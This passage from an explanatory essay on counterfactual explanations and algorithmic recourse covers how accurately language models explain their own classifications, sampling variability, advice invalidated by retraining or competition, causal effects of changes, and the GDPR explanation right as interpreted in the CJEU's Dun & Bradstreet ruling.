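Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. The largest models' edits still failed in 6% to 13% of cases, and someone who relied on one of those explanations would have made the change without getting the result they wanted.

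With the basic instructions, the largest models changed between 12% and 23% of the text. When the researchers told the models to list the decisive words first and change only those, the edits were usually smaller but did not consistently work more often. Keeping the classification and the edit in one conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 comparisons.

A small edit to a text can greatly change its meaning. In the paper's illustration, a review that calls a film dull and predictable becomes one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. The new classification is unsurprising, and the edit doesn't show how far the criticism could be softened before the classification changed. Kalyvas and colleagues did not look for the smallest successful edit, which would be very hard to identify among all possible texts.

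Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using data with only two to four features, such as a person's age and education. They asked seven language models about every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew which change was smallest.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked but changed much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on average it overshot the smallest change by 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance, depending on the task. When asked what would push a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases.

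When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the task of predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found an exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer. Telling the model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

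These models are now old, and larger or newer ones may do better. But an organisation doesn't have to rely on a model's explanation of its own decision. If the decision depends on only a few inputs, a program can try changes to them, starting with the smallest, and run the language model on each. The researchers found the correct answers this way.

### One run or many

A solver can prove that every optimal plan includes the request, but a language model's answer to a changed case comes with no such proof. The answer may also differ the next time the model is run, because most systems choose words partly at random. A slight change in the instructions can affect the result too.

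Kalyvas and colleagues turned off random sampling and classified each edited text once, so their success rates apply to one sampling setting and one wording of the instructions. Mayne and colleagues tested how much this matters by running Llama 3.3 70B with random sampling on 50 versions of the instructions for the income task. Its predictions were stable except very close to the boundary between the two answers. They found that 91.4% of the proposed changes that had originally failed also failed in all 50 versions, so random variation doesn't explain most of the failures.

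Variation is a bigger problem for changes that succeed, because the smallest one lies just across the boundary, where the answers are least stable. A larger change would be more reliable but would require the person to do more than necessary.

Suppose a language model approves a changed application with probability p. If p is 0.6, the explanation will seem correct in 60% of single runs. If n independent runs all approve it, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.05^(1/n).

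| Runs, all approved | Lowest plausible approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single approval therefore rules out very little. The original application also needs repeated runs. If the language model approves it three times in ten without any change, the refusal was partly due to chance, and an approval after the change may be too. The explanation should then give both rates, for example that the change would raise the chance of approval from 30% to 90%.

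The runs should use the same instructions and settings as the real decisions. Turning off random sampling makes the test repeatable, but if the real system samples at random, the applicant may still get a different answer from the one in the test.

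## What a passed check does not establish

When the solver confirms that project C would have won a grant at 10 points, the result holds only for one version of the fund's rules, one set of competitors and one edit to the data. C's team may need six months to earn those points. Researchers call advice on how to reverse an automated decision *algorithmic recourse*, and have found several ways someone can follow correct advice and still be refused again.

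### The model changes before the person returns

Banks and other organisations retrain their classifiers as new data arrive, so a change that the old classifier accepted may be refused by the new one. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens. They trained a classifier and computed a successful change for each person it refused. They then trained a second classifier of the same type on newer or corrected data and counted how many of the changed cases the second classifier refused.

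The data were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school results from Jordan and Kuwait, and a German credit dataset before and after a correction. The table shows the share of advice from Wachter and colleagues' method that failed.

| Classifier | Bail, two years later | Schools, other country | Credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
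| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

Failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so no single figure is typical. Accuracy did not predict the failure rate either. On the bail data, both neural networks were about 99% accurate before and after retraining, but nearly all the advice failed for one and almost none for the other. The school figures are the weakest evidence about the passage of time, since each dataset had fewer than 130 pupils and the two came from different countries, whereas a real applicant would reapply in the same one.

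Rawal and colleagues also argue mathematically that advice asking for smaller changes is more likely to fail. The smallest successful change lies just across the boundary between refusal and approval, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo it. For a linear classifier whose boundary moves against applicants by a distance δ, they derive a failure rate of 1 − e^(−ρδ), assuming that the distances by which advice clears the old boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ. If advice clears the boundary by 1 unit on average and the boundary moves by half a unit, 39% of it fails. Doubling the average clearance reduces this to 22%, but applicants then have to make larger changes.

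Robust methods add such a margin deliberately. In the general form given by Artelt and colleagues, the method looks for the smallest change that works for every model in a set of plausible future models, instead of only for the present one. In GRANTS, suppose A and B might each score up to one point more in the next round. B and C together must then score more than A and B together even if A scores 10. B counts equally in both totals, so C needs 11 points, and its team has to gain four points instead of three.

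The guarantee covers only the changes on the list, so a strong new project could still beat B and C. Someone also has to decide how much extra change the added safety is worth. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) mentions a method by Pawelczyk and colleagues that leaves this choice to the person who receives the advice.

Margins are least reliable when requirements keep moving in the same direction. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows theoretically that trends can invalidate both standard and robust advice. For example, a margin that covers one year's rise in the required income may not cover three years' rise. The paper proposes estimating the trend from past data and aiming for the predicted requirement, which helps only to the extent that past data predict later requirements.

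### Other people follow the same advice

Advice can also fail when the rules don't change. Suppose the GRANTS fund has refused another project, F, which costs 6 and is worth 7. The solver confirms that C would win with 10 points, and a separate check confirms the same for F. Both teams then reach 10. B and C are now worth 16, and so are B and F, but C and F together cost 11, so the fund can pay for only one of them. Both checks were correct because each assumed that the other team's score would not change.

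Fonseca and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, starting with 100 loan applicants. At each of 50 steps, the ten with the highest scores get a loan and leave, and between 8 and 12 new applicants arrive. Everyone else learns what it would have taken to reach the cut-off, which is the lowest score that got a loan, and may act on it before the next step. They define *recourse reliability* as the share of people reaching the previous cut-off who then got a loan.

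In the simplest version, each refused applicant has a fixed probability of following the advice exactly. When this probability was about one half or more and at least nine newcomers arrived at each step, reliability was close to zero because too many people competed for too few loans. The first step leaves 90 people without a loan. If half of them follow the advice, about 45 reach the old cut-off and compete for ten loans. Most of them miss out and wait at the cut-off, where more people join them at the next step.

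The cut-off hardly moved in this version, so a bank that monitored only the cut-off would have seen no problem. In another version, people improved by random amounts, and the cut-off fell over time when there were fewer newcomers than loans. In that case the advice was safe to follow, but some people did more than they needed to.

These applicants are artificial, with two randomly generated features each, and their behaviour follows simple assumptions. The simulation shows how advice can fail, but not how often a real bank's advice fails.

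In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) tries to correct for the effect in advance with an algorithm that predicts how the cut-off will move if people follow the advice, then chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, this made advice considerably more reliable than aiming for the old cut-off. Individual targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort from people. At low and medium success rates, a single common target often gave a better trade-off between success and effort.

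However, no set of targets can create more places. If a university admits 20% of applicants, at most a quarter of those it rejected can get in, and only if everyone it originally admitted loses their place. Jabbari also assumes that everyone who receives a recommendation follows it and that people above the original cut-off make no changes. Real applicants who expect to be overtaken might well try to improve too.

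Having several lenders helps if they have spare capacity. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) consider people who each receive advice from several lenders with limited numbers of loans. If three people all get their easiest advice from a bank with one loan left, two must meet another bank's harder conditions or go without. A central planner can reduce the total effort by matching people to lenders, and further by moving loans to the lenders whose conditions are easiest to meet. Competing banks have no such planner, so this is more realistic for, say, the branches of one bank.

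### One change causes others

A solver can raise an applicant's income and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely possible in practice. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that describing the data that would have led to approval, as a counterfactual explanation does, is not the same as telling someone what to do. An action that changes one thing also changes whatever depends on it.

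Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of euros, and approves a loan if the total is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 has a total of 50. Suppose also that this person's savings always settle at 5 less than half their income.

| Change | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Edit income alone | 40 | 10 | 60 |
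| Earn 35, and save more as a result | 35 | 12.5 | 60 |

The usual method gives 40 as the income the applicant needs, although 35 would be enough once the savings rise with the income. Re-solving doesn't reveal the mistake, because changing the income to 35 while leaving the savings at 10 gives a total of only 55, and the check rejects a change that would have worked.

A change can also pass the check and then fail in practice. C's team might reach 10 points by hiring more staff, which raises the project's cost from 5 to 7. B and C then cost 11, which is over budget, so the fund pays for A and B as before. The check passed because it changed C's value but kept C's cost at 5.

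Causal methods use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each quantity in terms of its direct causes. To predict the effect of an action, we set the quantity that the person changes to its new value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and leave the rest alone. The solver can then check the complete new case. Fonseca and colleagues note that people may need to change fewer things with causal methods, since the other changes follow by themselves.

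Artelt and colleagues point out that the causal model is often unknown in practice, so someone has to estimate its equations from data or define them with experts. The advice to earn 35 fails if the applicant spends the extra income instead of saving half of it. A causal model doesn't protect against retraining either. When Rawal and colleagues tested causal advice on the credit data, none of it failed for logistic regression, but 96% failed for the random forest.

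Some changes improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* describes a hypothetical university that counts the books in an applicant's home as a sign of academic ability. Buying 1,000 books would raise an applicant's score but teach them nothing unless they read the books. If many applicants did this, the university would have good reason to stop counting books, and the advice to buy them would stop working.

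### The program and the real rules

Re-solving tests a change against the rules in the program, which may not be the rules that decide the case. Suppose the staff who run the BOOKING machine require new users to take a safety course, but nobody has told the modeller. The solver confirms a booking from 8:00 to 14:00, and the staff turn the group away at 8:00. Running the solver again would not reveal the missing rule. A mistranslated constraint can go unnoticed in the same way, as we saw with language models.

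A real mismatch seems to have occurred in the case behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that handled her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal. Any counterfactual based on the score she received would have been useless, since that score gave no reason to refuse her.

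An organisation can look for such differences by running its explanation program on past cases and comparing the results with the actual decisions. If the program reproduces 300 randomly chosen decisions without an error, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong in less than 1% of such cases. We can be less confident about changed cases, which lie close to the boundary and may be unlike most past ones.

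### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example, in recital 71, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

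Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations would meet and exceed the GDPR's transparency requirements.

The CJEU settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025, when it held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

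The Court also said that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. A statement that higher savings would have secured a loan doesn't reveal that the lender also considered the applicant's address, so a counterfactual may need to come with a list of inputs.

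The judgment does not require the change to be the smallest possible, to be within the person's power, or to work if they apply again. But the words "actually applied" give organisations a reason to check their answers against the real system, since a counterfactual computed from a simplified copy of a classifier might describe a procedure that nobody used.

Less than two weeks later, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) told the financial industry in a circular that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, because the information must relate to the individual case. It repeated the Court's remark about different data and warned that violations could lead to fines.

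These rules cover only some of the refusals discussed so far. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company whose project lost in GRANTS could not rely on it. The rules can still apply when a human makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

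Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret entitled it to withhold further information. The GDPR protects trade secrets and the rights of others, but under recital 63 this should not lead to a refusal of all information. The CJEU therefore ruled that an organisation claiming such protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

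Solvers sharpen the conflict because they compare applicants with one another. An explanation can reveal someone else's data even if it changes only the data of the person who asks. Suppose C's team knows the costs, the size of the fund and the winners, and learns that 10 is the lowest whole-number score that would guarantee C a grant. With that score, B and C together must be worth exactly one point more than A and B. Since B is in both pairs, A must have scored 9.

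The fund could give a less exact answer, such as "12 points would have been enough", but C's team would then aim higher than necessary. Alternatively, as the Court's procedure suggests, an authority that receives the complete data could run the solver itself and confirm the explanation without showing the competitors' scores to anyone else.

### Contesting decisions and keeping promises

Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that people don't only use them to plan a second application. Korikov and colleagues list three responses to a decision: accept it, act to change it, or contest it as an unfair use of the data. Later changes to the model or improvements by others don't matter to a person contesting a decision. If C's team learns that 10 points would have won and finds that the fund recorded a reviewer's 10 as a 7, it has a strong case. The CJEU likewise said the main purpose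 of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision.

This reply deals with retraining and later competition, but not with a program that differs from the real rules, because the explanation of the original refusal would then be wrong too. It also offers little to people whose data are correct and who don't object to the rule, because they want to know what to do next.

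Fonseca and colleagues suggest that advice should give a deadline for making the changes and the probability of success if the applicant meets it. They point out that an organisation can measure how many new and returning applicants it gets and how much people typically improve, and use these figures to predict the cut-off. A lender could also check its records to see how many people followed its earlier advice and then got a loan. An expiry date alone doesn't guarantee that the advice will hold until then, since the model could change the next day.

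A lender could make a stronger commitment by promising to judge returning applicants by the old model for six months if they have made the recommended changes. This removes the risk from retraining, though the lender may have to approve some loans that its new model rates as too risky. In BOOKING, the staff could hold the 8:00 slot until the group has found the extra ten euros.

Promises are harder to keep when places are limited. The GRANTS fund could promise to set aside 5 units for C in the next round if C reaches 10 points. If it made a similar promise to F, it would need 11 units in total but have only 10. The fund can detect this before promising anything by adding both grants as constraints and running the solver again.
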